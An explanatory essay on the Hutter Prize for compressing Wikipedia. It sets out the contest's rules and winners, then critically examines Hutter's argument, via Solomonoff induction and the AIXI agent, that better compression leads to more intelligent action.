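# From optimal compression to optimal action: Hutter's argument for the Hutter Prize

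## What the Hutter Prize rewards and the ideas behind it

The Hutter Prize is a standing award for compressing text. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter launched it in 2006 and funds it himself. It pays anyone who can store a particular piece of the English Wikipedia, without losing a character, in clearly fewer bytes than the previous record holder. Hutter created the prize because he thinks compressing well is closely related to acting intelligently; saving disk space is at most a side benefit. Compression is also much easier to measure than intelligence. "While intelligence is a slippery concept, file sizes are hard numbers," he writes on the contest's main page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*. The contest draws on his mathematical theory of an ideal agent, AIXI, which combines a universal predictor with exhaustive planning.

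### The contest

The text is enwik9, the first billion bytes of a copy of the English Wikipedia from 3 March 2006. That is roughly as much as a person can read in a lifetime (James Bowery, *Hutter Prize Goes Big*, 2020). About three quarters of it is clean text, and the rest is tables, links and markup.

An entrant to the Hutter Prize submits a compressor, which turns enwik9 into an archive. The archive must itself be a program that reproduces all billion bytes exactly when run with no input. The score S is the size of the compressor plus the size of the archive. Neither program may draw on outside files, dictionaries or a network, use a graphics processor, or use more than 10 GB of memory. Each must finish within 70,000/T hours, where T is the machine's score on a standard speed test, or about 50 hours on an ordinary PC. In *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, the prize's long page of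 questions and answers, Hutter explains that he limits computing resources because more of them improve the compression from the same algorithm, and he wants to pay for ideas, not hardware.

The award is €500,000 × (L − S)/L, where L is the size of the previous record and S is the size of the new one. An entry that is 2% smaller than the record earns 2% of the fund, and the fund does not shrink afterwards. Improvements under 1% earn nothing.

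Hutter began in 2006 with a smaller file, enwik8 (the first 100 million bytes of the same text), and a fund of €50,000, because the home computers of the day would have struggled with the full gigabyte. Even so, the first winner, Alexander Rhatushnyak, had to cycle eight kilometres to a friend's machine to test his code. In February 2020 Hutter multiplied everything by ten: file, money, time and memory. For nearly a year nobody beat the new baseline of 116,673,681 bytes, and he temporarily relaxed the terms to get the contest moving. The prize page lists these awards:

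| Date | Winner | File | Total size (bytes) | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2006 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | enwik8 | 17,073,018 | €3,416 |
| May 2007 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | enwik8 | 16,481,655 | €1,732 |
| May 2009 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | enwik8 | 15,949,688 | €1,614 |
| Nov 2017 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | enwik8 | 15,284,944 | €2,085 |
| May 2021 | Artemiy Margaritov | enwik9 | 115,352,938 | €9,000 |
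| July 2023 | Saurabh Kumar | enwik9 | 114,156,155 | €5,187 |
| Feb 2024 | Kaido Orav | enwik9 | 112,578,322 | €6,911 |
| Sept 2024 | Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll | enwik9 | 110,793,128 | €7,950 |

The headline of the same page gives the total paid out as €29,945, but that covers only the first seven awards. All eight come to €37,895. As of June 2026 the page listed no later winner, and the next one will have to get below 109,685,197 bytes. A more recent submission, *cmix-obias*, is built on a descendant of Orav and Knoll's program but is not listed among the winners.

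Some programs have compressed enwik9 to a smaller size than the prize record. Matt Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks compressors on the same file without the prize's limits on time and hardware, and without counting the compressor's size. Its leading result in March 2026 was 107,261,318 bytes. Tommy He's *tufazip* (2026) then reached 105,388,353 bytes with a neural network as its only predictor, and ranked second when he submitted it in September. The prize would not admit a program like this, which needs two Nvidia B200 graphics processors and about a week to run, as Downing (2026) reported in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB*. By late November, a dozen hybrid programs could beat it.

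### How a probability becomes a file size

Most modern compressors combine a predictor with an encoder. The predictor works through the file from the beginning, and before each character or word it gives a probability to everything that might come next. The encoder then stores the character or word that actually comes next in log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the predictor gave it.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is" and the next word is "Paris". A program that has only counted how often each word occurs might give "Paris" a probability of 1/1024, so the word takes 10 bits to encode. A program that has learned the connection between France and Paris might give it 1/2, so it takes one bit. Each doubling of the probability saves exactly one bit. Over several words, the probabilities multiply and the bits add. Three words with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 have a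 joint probability of 1/64 and take 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. For a file with probability P under the model, the total is log₂(1/P) bits, which is called the file's *code length* under that model.

The logarithm comes from a limit on how many short codewords a code can have. There are eight strings of three bits, so a three-bit codeword uses an eighth of the available room, and a one-bit codeword uses half. For a decoder to tell consecutive codewords apart, their shares cannot add up to more than 1, just as probabilities cannot. The code with the shortest average length gives each outcome a share equal to its probability, so an outcome with probability p gets a codeword of about log₂(1/p) bits.

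Arithmetic coding, the method in general use, does this for a whole file at once. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into slices, one for each possible first character, with widths equal to the predicted probabilities. It keeps the slice for the character that actually occurs, divides that slice the same way for the second character, and so on. The final interval has width P, and writing a number inside it takes about log₂(1/P) bits. The decompressor recovers the text by running the same predictor and checking at each step which slice the number falls in.

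The prize record is 0.89 bits per byte of Wikipedia, with the programs included. A predictor that always gave the correct next byte a probability of 54% would do about as well. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English text contains between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per character. From the lower figure, Hutter estimates that humans might be able to compress enwik9 to 75 MB. Developers of language models minimise the same quantity, since the training loss is the code length of the training text.

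### Why the program's own size counts

If only the compressed data counted, the contest would be trivial to win. An entrant could write a one-gigabyte "decompressor" that contains enwik9 and prints it, alongside an archive of zero bytes. In terms of probabilities, this program gives enwik9 a probability of 1 and every other file a probability of 0, so the code length is log₂(1/1) = 0. The remedy is to charge for the model M as well as for the data X:

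total = C(M) + log₂(1/P(X | M)),

where C(M) is the number of bits it takes to write the model down. The memoriser now pays for the full gigabyte in the first term. A program that treats all files as equally likely pays almost nothing in the first term and the full gigabyte in the second. Any saving has to come from regularities that take less space to state than they save.

Large neural networks can still compete, even though their learned parameters can take up more space than enwik9 itself, because an entry can ship the network untrained. The compressor predicts each piece of text, stores it, then trains on it. The decompressor starts from the same blank network and repeats the same training as it recovers the text, so the entry doesn't need to store the learned parameters. The tufazip program by He works largely this way. Its network has 163 million parameters, which at two bytes each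 would fill 326 MB, three times the size of the entire entry. It includes only a pre-trained starting point of 4.33 MB, which must still save more bytes than it adds.

Because the program's size counts toward the score, entrants gain nothing by storing the text verbatim in the program, but they can still tune it to the file. The rules allow a compressor that fails on every file except enwik9, and the changes listed for *fx2-cmix*, the current record holder, include a transform specific to Wikipedia and a new order for the articles. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, suspects that recent entries overfit the file, meaning that they exploit its quirks and would do less well on other text. Hutter replies that hand-made rules will bring only limited gains, and that a program that learns the rules from the data will compress other text well too. This is a prediction about how future records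 will be set, and the scoring doesn't require entrants to set them that way.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the Solomonoff prior

Hutter gives the example of a string of a thousand digits beginning 14159. Only someone who recognises them as the decimals of π can shorten the string or guess the next digit, using a short program that prints as many decimals as needed. A string's *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K(x) for a string x, is the number of bits in the shortest program that prints it. Switching programming languages changes K(x) by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages. K(enwik9) is the smallest size to which enwik9 could be compressed, and each record in the contest is an upper bound on it.

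Nobody can compute K exactly. To check that no shorter program prints enwik9, one would have to run every shorter program and see what it prints. Some of them run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can distinguish those from programs that are just slow. Contestants can lower the upper bound on K by finding shorter programs, but one who reached the minimum would have no way of knowing it. Hutter points out that if simple laws and a simple starting state determine the whole history of the universe, then a program that simulates the universe and specifies where enwik9 appears in it might take only a few kilobytes.

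K is based on a single program, but for prediction it is better to use all the programs that fit the data. The *Solomonoff prior*, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, does this. It is the probability M(x) that a computer's output begins with x when each bit of its program is chosen by a coin flip. A particular program of length ℓ comes up with probability 2^−ℓ, so M(x) is the sum of 2^−ℓ over all programs whose output begins with x (leaving out those that only add unread bits to a shorter one), and short programs contribute most of that sum.

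Suppose only two programs on an imaginary computer produce output beginning 010101. Program A is 10 bits long and prints 01 forever. Program B is 14 bits long and prints 010101, then 1s forever. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/16,384, a ratio of 16 to 1, so the prior gives a probability of 16/17, or about 94%, that the next digit is 0. The string's code length, log₂(1/M(x)), is about 9.9 bits, slightly less than the length of program A alone. The prior is a quantitative form of Ockham's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well. It favors the shorter program but still gives some weight to the longer one, which could be right.

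The Solomonoff prior is not computable either. A program that has not yet printed x may still do so, no matter how long it has run, so one can only add up the contributions found so far and approach M(x) from below. Real compressors and language models have to use computable predictors that cover far fewer possibilities.

### Agents and environments

A compressor works on text that has already been written. But Hutter informally defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", so he needs terms for describing actions to state the definition precisely.

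A commuter chooses each morning between the motorway and a back road. Her choice is her *action*. The roads, the traffic and everything else that responds to it make up the *environment*. Each trip gives her a *percept*, which consists of an observation (what she saw on the way) and a *reward*, a number whose total she wants to maximize. Here the reward can be minus the number of minutes she spent driving. The next morning she chooses again, so actions and percepts alternate. The record of her actions and percepts up to a given morning is her history.

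A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, for instance "take the back road on the first day, and stay with it if it took less than half an hour". The *value* of a policy is the total reward she can expect from following it, and the *horizon* is the number of future steps she considers. Suppose the motorway always takes 30 minutes, and the back road takes either 20 minutes every day or 50 minutes every day, with equal odds. With a horizon of one morning, the motorway has a value of −30 and the back road −35, so she should stay on the motorway. With a horizon of five mornings, staying on the motorway has a value of −150. Trying the back road once and then keeping to whichever is faster has a value of −35 − 4 × 25 = −135, where 25 is the average of 20 and 30. She should therefore try the back road if her horizon is five mornings, even though her beliefs about the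 roads are the same.

The commuter needs prediction, since she cannot compare the two roads without estimating how long each takes. But her situation differs from that of a program compressing enwik9. What she sees depends on which road she takes, and she can lose half an hour to a wrong forecast. The text of enwik9 stays the same whatever the program predicts. The program makes no choices and has no goal, and its errors only make the compressed file longer. Fraser asks whether a system that does better at the prize is really more "intelligent". If intelligence means achieving goals, how can a contest that scores a passive predictor be about intelligence?

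## Hutter's argument from compression to action

Hutter's answer goes by way of prediction. A program that compresses well also predicts well, an agent that can predict its environment is in a good position to act in it, and decision theory tells it how to turn predictions into actions. On the Hutter Prize's question-and-answer page this takes a single paragraph. The mathematics is in his papers, starting in 2000, and it comes down to four premises:

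1. Compressing data better means predicting it better.
2. The Solomonoff prior, used as a predictor, learns to predict any computable source, and the complexity of the source limits its total error.
3. If an agent knows its environment, expectimax planning gives it the best possible actions.
4. If it doesn't, it can put a universal mixture of all computable environments in place of the true one and plan in the same way. This agent is AIXI.

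The first three premises are based on theorems. The fourth is a definition, and Hutter added a conjecture about how well the agent would perform.

### From code length to prediction

Arithmetic coding turns a predictor into a compressor. Any compressor can also be turned into a predictor by compressing the text so far, then compressing it again with each possible next character added. If adding an "e" makes the compressed file one bit longer and adding a "q" makes it ten bits longer, the compressor in effect assigns "e" a probability of 1/2 and "q" a probability of 1/1024.

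In Hutter's example of the digits of π, a program that finds no pattern needs log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits per digit, while a program that computes π has a fixed length, however many digits it prints.

When the data are partly random, the link holds on average. Suppose a coin is fair but a predictor gives heads a probability of 90%. Encoding heads then takes 0.15 bits and encoding tails takes 3.32 bits, an average of 1.74 bits per toss. A predictor that gives heads 50% uses exactly 1 bit. No predictor can use fewer bits on average than one that gives the true probabilities, so the extra bits measure how wrong a predictor is.

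Compressed size reflects a program's total prediction error, so it doesn't show which parts of the text the program predicted badly. Two programs might compress Wikipedia to the same size, one because it is good at predicting dates and the other because it is good at predicting grammar. They would score the same for the prize, but the first would be much more useful to an agent that needs to know a date.

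### Solomonoff's convergence theorem

Recognising π is easy for a program that someone wrote with π in mind. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that his prior can manage without such help. Let μ be the true source of the data, which may be random as long as a computer can calculate its probabilities, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that does so. For a sequence of bits, compare the probability that the prior gives to the next bit being 0 with the true probability, and square the difference. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, states the bound on the expected total over all steps, up to a constant:

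total squared error ≤ ½ · ln 2 · K(μ)

The sum on the left has infinitely many terms but is finite, so the errors must shrink to zero and the prior's predictions converge to the true probabilities.

The proof is short and depends on compression. The prior is a sum over all programs, in which μ has a weight of at least about 2^−K(μ), so it gives every string x a probability of at least 2^−K(μ) · μ(x). Coding the data with the prior therefore takes at most K(μ) bits more than coding them with μ itself, however long the data run. Each prediction error adds to this excess, so K(μ) also limits the total error.

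If a 100-bit program can print a deterministic sequence, the prior can give the correct next bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 100 times. Each such failure at least halves the probability that the prior gives the sequence so far, and that probability never falls below 2^-100. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a related bound: the probabilities that the prior gives to wrong bits add up to at most 100 × ln 2, or about 69, over the whole infinite sequence.

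The theorem gives little information about when the errors occur. The prior always assigns some probability to the pattern breaking at a moment that is easy to describe, such as the millionth step, because "carry on until step 1,000,000, then change" is a short program. Hutter notes in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) that the prior's predictions can be poor at such moments. The bound can also be very loose when the source is complex. In one case from Hutter's *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007), it allows nearly a million errors, while a finer bound that accounts for the first observation allows only a constant number.

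A more serious problem in applying the theorem is that real programs can only approximate the prior, and the guarantee does not carry over to a close approximation. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) measures the gap between the two as the expected extra code length on data drawn from the mixture. However small the gap, there are infinitely many sources for which the total squared error can be of the order of the gap divided by the source's weight in the mixture. With a gap of 0.001 and a weight of 2^−20, about one in a million, that is of the order of 1,000, compared with the exact prior's bound of about 7 for a 20-bit source. The proof places the errors in histories that are very unlikely under the mixture, where they add almost nothing to the expected code length, and then picks a source that always produces one of those histories.

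Good compression also doesn't show that a program is approximating Solomonoff's predictor. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) gives the example of LZW, an older method that builds a dictionary of strings without weighing programs against each other. Language models may learn much richer structure, but a short code length alone doesn't establish that they weight possible programs by 2^−ℓ. The theorem covers Solomonoff's prior, so a Hutter Prize entry would need a separate argument.

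### The best actions in a known environment

Now suppose the agent knows the true probabilities. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Hutter and the AI researcher Shane Legg describe a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads or two heads a quarter of the time each, so the player should always guess one. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up in 64% of rounds and one head in 32%, so a player who knows this should always guess two.

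The guess has no effect on later tosses, whereas every move in chess changes what can happen afterwards. If the only reward is a 1 for winning, an agent that looks only one move ahead has no basis for choosing between moves until a win is one move away.

Expectimax deals with this by working backwards from the horizon. For each history that could lead up to the last step, it calculates the expected reward of every action and keeps the best. One step earlier, it adds these values to the immediate rewards, averages over the possible percepts, and again keeps the best action. It repeats this until it reaches the present. The value V of a history h is then

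V(h) = max over a of Σₓ μ(x | h, a) · [r(x) + V(h, a, x)],

where a is an action, x is a percept, r(x) is the reward in it, and V is zero beyond the horizon. The commuter in the previous section was doing the same sum when she counted the minutes she would save on later mornings by trying the back road once.

No policy has a higher expected total reward within the horizon than expectimax, because expectimax compares all the alternatives at every history. The mathematician Richard Bellman worked out the general method in the 1950s. The computation required grows exponentially with the horizon, but Hutter doesn't limit computation at this stage.

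### The AIXI equation

Hutter's idea was to join two theories that each lack what the other has. Decision theory suits active agents in known environments and Solomonoff's theory suits passive prediction in unknown ones, as Hutter explains in *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments*. He kept the expectimax formula and replaced μ, which the agent doesn't know, with a Solomonoff prior extended to programs that take actions as input. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, set out the resulting agent. In the later notation of his *Open Problems*, AIXI's action in cycle k is

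aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^−ℓ(q)

Here a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards, and m is the last cycle that counts. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

The q at the far right is a program that acts as the environment. It is ℓ(q) bits long and has weight 2^−ℓ(q). The universal computer U runs it.

The sum before this weight covers every program that would output exactly the percepts o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ if the agent took the actions a₁ to aₘ. The cycles before k have already happened, so any program that would have produced different percepts in those cycles drops out of the sum. This is the only way AIXI learns.

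The square brackets contain the total reward from cycle k to cycle m in one possible future. Multiplying this total by the sum of the weights gives how much that future should count.

The alternating sums and maxima form an expectimax calculation. It averages over the last percept, chooses the best last action, averages over the percept before that, and so on back to the present. The "arg max" at the far left returns the best current action, whereas a plain "max" would return its value. AIXI takes this action, receives a percept and repeats the calculation.

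The weights don't have to add up to 1, because dividing them all by the same number doesn't change which action ranks highest. Each program is deterministic, but the formula also covers noisy environments, because a noisy environment behaves like a weighted mixture of deterministic ones.

Because rewards are part of the percept, AIXI can learn what earns them along with everything else. But the equation does not specify where rewards come from, and someone or something outside the agent has to supply them.

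### Why the shortest program is not enough

Suppose that only two programs still fit the history, one of 2 bits and one of 4 bits, and that AIXI has a single action left to take. Their weights are 2^−2 = 1/4 and 2^−4 = 1/16, which become 0.8 and 0.2 when scaled to add up to 1.

| Action | Reward under the 2-bit program (weight 0.8) | Reward under the 4-bit program (weight 0.2) | Expected reward |
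|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.92 |

AIXI picks B. Under the shorter program, A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0.9, so an agent that assumed this program was true would pick A and risk one unit of reward to gain 0.1.

AIXI's choice depends on how much longer the second program is. If it had 6 bits instead of 4, the weights would be 16/17 and 1/17, the expected rewards would be 0.94 for A and 0.91 for B, and AIXI would pick A. If the agent had another action to take in the original example, it could also learn from the first. A reward of 0.9 from B would rule out the 4-bit program, under which B gives a reward of 1, and AIXI would switch to A.

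AIXI keeps every hypothesis that fits its experience, weighted as in the Solomonoff prior. Hutter credits this approach equally to Ockham and to the Greek philosopher Epicurus, who taught that one should keep every hypothesis that fits. *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (Mahoney, 2006) gives the common but inaccurate summary that Hutter proved the best an agent can do is to "guess that the environment is controlled by the shortest program" that fits its experience. This is a fair rule of thumb because the shortest program often dominates the weighted sum, but it fails when the stakes are high for a less likely possibility.

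Mahoney makes a larger claim in the same passage, under the heading "Compression is Equivalent to General Intelligence". He says Hutter proved that finding the optimal behaviour of a rational agent is equivalent to compressing its observations. When Bowery (2006) posted the passage to a Usenet group under the same title, David Kinny replied that Hutter's 2000 paper never mentions compression. Kinny accepted one half of the equivalence, that an agent with an exact model of its observations could also compress them optimally. But optimal compression does not imply optimal behaviour. Two agents with the same history and the same weights of 0.8 and 0.2 will compress that history equally well, even if one uses the weights to find the action with the most reward and the other to find the action with the least.

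Mahoney answered that the prize was meant to support "the lesser goal of language modeling", and that he had brought in AIXI because it helped justify the approach. This position is much more modest than the heading suggests.

He had also written that Hutter "essentially" proved Occam's razor. In the version Bowery posted, the argument is that there are infinitely many programs, so no probability distribution can go on giving long ones as much probability as short ones. Dmitry Kazakov correctly objected in the same thread that this only constrains the distribution beyond some length, since for any length N, one can choose a distribution that gives no probability to programs shorter than N. AIXI favours short programs because Hutter chose a prior that does, and the theorems describe what follows from that choice.

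Mahoney has another argument that does not need AIXI. Suppose a machine knew the probability P(s) of every string s that could occur in human conversation. For a question q, it could assign each answer a the probability P(qa)/P(q) and sample its reply from that distribution. A judge who used the same probabilities could not tell the machine from a person, so it would pass the Turing test. Here prediction leads to action without planning or reward, because the machine does what a person would probably have done. If the argument works, it shows how to get a machine that converses like the people whose language it has modelled, but it gives no reason to think the machine would be better than those people at reaching a goal.

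### Three conclusions

The four premises can seem to support any of three conclusions:

- (a) Ideal prediction, ideal planning and a given reward together define an ideal agent, AIXI.
- (b) If the planning and the reward stay the same, better compression leads to better action.
- (c) Compression ratio measures intelligence.

Hutter's construction provides (a). *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) states it in two lines of modern notation. The construction assigns a weight to every environment in some class, forms the weighted mixture, and defines AIXI as the optimal policy in that mixture. By definition, then, no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under the same weights.

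Hutter also hoped that AIXI would learn about as fast as any agent could in whatever environment it faced. In 2003 he labelled this a "Claim" and worded it as something "we expect". He had already described the obstacle in his 2000 paper. The mixture's predictions converge to the truth for the actions the agent takes, but to choose an action the agent must also compare the ones it doesn't take, and the theorem guarantees nothing about those. In 2009 he wrote that for agents, unlike for prediction, "victory cannot be claimed yet". Other researchers have since shown that with a badly chosen prior AIXI may never learn to act optimally, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts.

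Hutter points out that AIXI does not exactly turn into Solomonoff's predictor, even if its only task is to guess the next symbol and it earns a reward for each correct guess. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) calls it curious that he could prove only weak and limited results about how well AIXI predicts.

The prize depends on conclusion (b), since entrants improve compression by a per cent or so at a time. But the premises describe a perfect predictor and don't rank imperfect ones. Suppose each percept consists of a picture and a reward of 0 or 1. Action A earns the reward with probability 0.6 and action B with probability 0.5. One predictor saves 500 bits on every picture but puts A's probability at 0.4, an error that loses only about 0.12 bits each time the agent takes A. Another predictor can't compress the pictures at all but gives the right probability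 for both actions. The same planner will choose B with the first predictor and A with the second, so the far better compressor produces the worse agent.

Better compression can also make no difference to an agent's reward. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment in which the reward is always at its maximum, whatever the agent does. Predicting what happens there is hopelessly difficult, but doing nothing is an optimal policy.

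An agent may not need to predict everything it sees. *A Model-Free Universal AI* presents an agent, called AIQI, that predicts only how much reward it will collect over a fixed number of future steps, rounded to one of a set number of levels. AIQI is still a universal predictor, but only of the quantity it tries to maximize. A defender of (b) could likewise restrict it to better prediction of reward. The Hutter Prize cannot test that version, because enwik9 contains no rewards.

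(b) may still usually be true. A predictor that improves broadly will probably improve on the things that matter, and Hutter's statement that good prediction is "key" to acting well is compatible with other things being needed. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses his theory in a way that allows for both points. It treats the pretraining of a large language model, which teaches the model to predict huge amounts of text, as a limited form of universal compression that gets better with scale. Under what it calls the AIXI "recipe", developers would still have to add explicit planning and decision-making to get a general agent.

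Conclusion (c) is the boldest. The prize's question-and-answer page comes close to asserting it when it says that compression ratios "can be regarded as intelligence measures" and that programs that compress enwik9 better than a human will predict better "and hence should be smarter". The idea has spread with the prize. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), which was inspired by the contest, describes the contest as resting on the premise that the ability to compress is equivalent to intelligence.

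Hutter also helped to write a formal definition of intelligence, and code length is not what it scores. The measure that he and Legg proposed in 2007 gives a policy π the score

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ),

where the sum is over computable environments μ and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ. Compression theory enters only through the weights 2^−K(μ), which make simple environments count for more. If the two programs in the example above were the only environments, a policy of taking A would score 1/4 × 1 + 1/16 × 0 = 0.25 and a policy of taking B would score 1/4 × 0.9 + 1/16 × 1 = 0.2875. A compressor takes no actions and earns no rewards, so it has no score until someone decides what its actions are and what they are worth.

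Unlike a compression contest, the definition has to settle questions such as how to weigh early rewards against later ones. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per cycle. The first agent is ahead after 100 cycles, with 90 to the second's 36, but behind after 1,000, with about 900 to 936. To avoid picking a cut-off, Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. How the rewards are spread over time then depends on the environment.

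The measure also has to account for luck. In one example, a stranger lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. Saying yes wins the note, until the thirteenth, when saying yes gets the player shot. An intelligent player would have learned to say yes by then, while a player who had noticed nothing might survive. Averaging over many environments gives a higher score to the policy that usually works.

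The measure has weaknesses of its own. AIXI maximises it, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the two use essentially the same weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to performance in decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that justifies the weights. The measure is also "only asymptotically computable", as Legg and Veness (2011) say in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, so building a usable test from it takes further work. A file size takes a second to read off, which is a good reason to run a contest on file sizes but doesn't show that they capture what this measure does.

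In 2009 Hutter made this objection to the C-test, which other researchers had developed in the late 1990s. The test sets problems based on compression and the continuation of sequences, and its results correlate with human IQ scores. Hutter complained that it "only deals with compression and (passive) sequence prediction", whereas people and machines can change their surroundings through their actions. He offered the reward-based measure as the remedy. His complaint applies equally to the Hutter Prize, which he had launched in 2006. The prize's page names compression and utility maximisation as two key concepts for a formal definition of intelligence, but the contest scores only compression.

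## The view that prediction is the hard part

A contest that scores only compression could still be a good route to intelligent machines if prediction is most of the difficulty, because engineers could then add planning fairly easily to a good enough predictor. Other researchers think the hard part is planning, exploration or the choice of goal. Hutter comes closest to defending the prediction view when he explains what AIXI leaves unsolved.

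### Chess and driving

In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter wrote that his theory "solves all conceptual problems" and that "only" (his quotation marks) computational ones remain. But he denied that unlimited computing would make AI trivial. It would make perfect chess trivial, since a program could follow every line of play to the end of the game, but not driving a car, because even stating that problem precisely is a challenge. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) adds that predicting the stock market and babysitting a nephew would also still seem difficult.

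The same short planning program could in principle handle both chess and driving. Expectimax needs a probability for each percept that could follow each action. In chess the rules give the result of every move, and the program can assume that the opponent will reply with the strongest move. Nobody can write down the corresponding probabilities for traffic. In *Marcus Hutter*, a 2020 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hutter asks how likely the driver in front of him is to brake. The answer depends on many things, some of them new to him, and here he brings in Solomonoff's predictor.

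A machine can replace practice at chess with computation, but if it has never received any data about drivers, it cannot work out how they behave, however long it runs. This is probably the best argument for the prediction view.

The planning and prediction parts of AIXI also differ in computability. Hutter told Fridman that planning is "computable, but intractable", meaning that a large enough computer would eventually finish an expectimax calculation for a known environment, whereas no computer would ever finish calculating Solomonoff's prior.

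Hutter also gave some practical evidence. Researchers who build language models often rank them by perplexity, which is code length in another form. He said they do this because models that compress text well also tend to do well at the tasks people want them for. He called the correlation strong but imperfect.

Driving is ill-defined in a second way, unrelated to prediction, because someone has to decide whether saving a minute is worth a slightly higher risk of a crash. Hutter acknowledges in *Marcus' Artificial Intelligence Page* that, except in special cases, people know neither the environment nor the utility function in advance. A perfect traffic forecast would supply the environment but not the utility function.

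### Estimating value with a compressor

If prediction is the hard part, a good predictor should need little else to produce good actions. Veness, Bellemare, Hutter and colleagues (2014) tried this with compressors in *Compress and Control*.

Their agent plays a video game and records each screen, the action it took, and the total reward over the next m steps. It sorts the screens into buckets, one for each combination of action and total reward, and trains a separate compressor on each bucket. When a new screen appears, the agent calculates how many bits each compressor would need to store it. A compressor trained on screens that preceded a win will need fewer bits for a similar screen.

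Bayes' rule turns these code lengths into a forecast of reward. For a screen s, an action a and a total reward z,

P(z | s, a) = P(s | z, a) · P(z | a) / Σ_z′ P(s | z′, a) · P(z′ | a),

where P(s | z, a) is 2 to the power of minus the number of bits. The value of the action is then the average of z under these probabilities.

Suppose that in the past, moving the paddle up led equally often to winning a point (+1) and to losing one (−1). The compressor for "up, then won" encodes the current screen in 100 bits, and the one for "up, then lost" encodes it in 102. The two-bit difference makes a win four times as likely as a loss, so the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and the value of moving up is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the same calculation gives −0.6 for moving down, the agent moves up.

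Only the difference between the buckets matters. A better compressor that saved 50 bits in each bucket would leave the value at 0.6, while one that saved two bits in the second bucket alone would lower it to zero. The method uses compressors to choose actions, but better compression does not by itself improve those choices.

Veness and colleagues proved that the estimated values converge to the true ones under three conditions:

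- The environment has finitely many states, and the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next.
- The agent follows a fixed policy that keeps bringing it back to every state, without locking it into a regular cycle.
- The compressors' probabilities themselves converge to the true ones.

If the compressors' errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n after n observations, the errors in the values do too, so halving them takes four times as much data. But the second condition fails once the agent uses the values to choose its actions, because its policy then changes whenever the values do. The theorem therefore applies to evaluating a policy but not to improving it.

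The evidence that better prediction improves action is experimental. In the Atari game Pong, the first player to 21 points wins, so scores range from −21 to 21. Each agent played 2 million steps, or about 37 hours of game time, and estimated its reward over the next 80 steps, about five seconds. An agent using Lempel-Ziv, the dictionary method behind zip files, averaged −0.09, roughly level with the computer opponent. An agent whose model counted patches of the screen averaged 3.29, and one whose model predicted each pixel from its neighbours averaged only −17.87. With a more sophisticated predictor called SkipCTS, the agent learned to play almost perfectly.

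Veness and colleagues also used SkipCTS in the conventional way, to simulate possible futures for a tree search. Their best such agent scored no higher than −14 in Pong, and in Freeway and Q*bert it did no better than random play. The bucket method did far better with orders of magnitude less computation. Prediction errors do more harm in simulation because each predicted screen is the starting point for the next, so the errors compound.

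They warned against drawing general conclusions from this comparison. Still, it counts against the view that the predictor determines how well an agent acts, since the same kind of predictor gave near-perfect play in one design and poor play in the other. The bucket method also has limits. It works only if the compressors detect what distinguishes good screens from bad ones, and its running time grows with the number of possible total rewards.

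The successful agent never looked ahead through possible moves. It repeatedly played and updated its values, and 37 hours of this experience took the place of a search.

### Predicting one's own actions

AIXI assumes that it will take the best action at every later step, so it has to search for those actions. In the 2020 interview, Hutter mentioned an "interesting alternative" in which the agent also predicts its own future actions. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, again including Hutter, developed this idea in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023).

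Their agent, Self-AIXI, uses AIXI's universal mixture of environments together with a second mixture, of policies. It treats its own past actions as data and uses them to reweight the policies, just as it uses percepts to reweight the environments. The value it gives to an action a after a history h is

Q(h, a) = Σ_π ω(π | h) · Σ_ν w(ν | h) · Q(π, ν, h, a).

Here ω(π | h) is the current weight of policy π, w(ν | h) is the current weight of environment ν, and the last term is the expected reward from taking action a in ν and then following π. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest value. That choice becomes new data about its own behaviour, so it predicts that it will act slightly better in future, which improves its next estimates.

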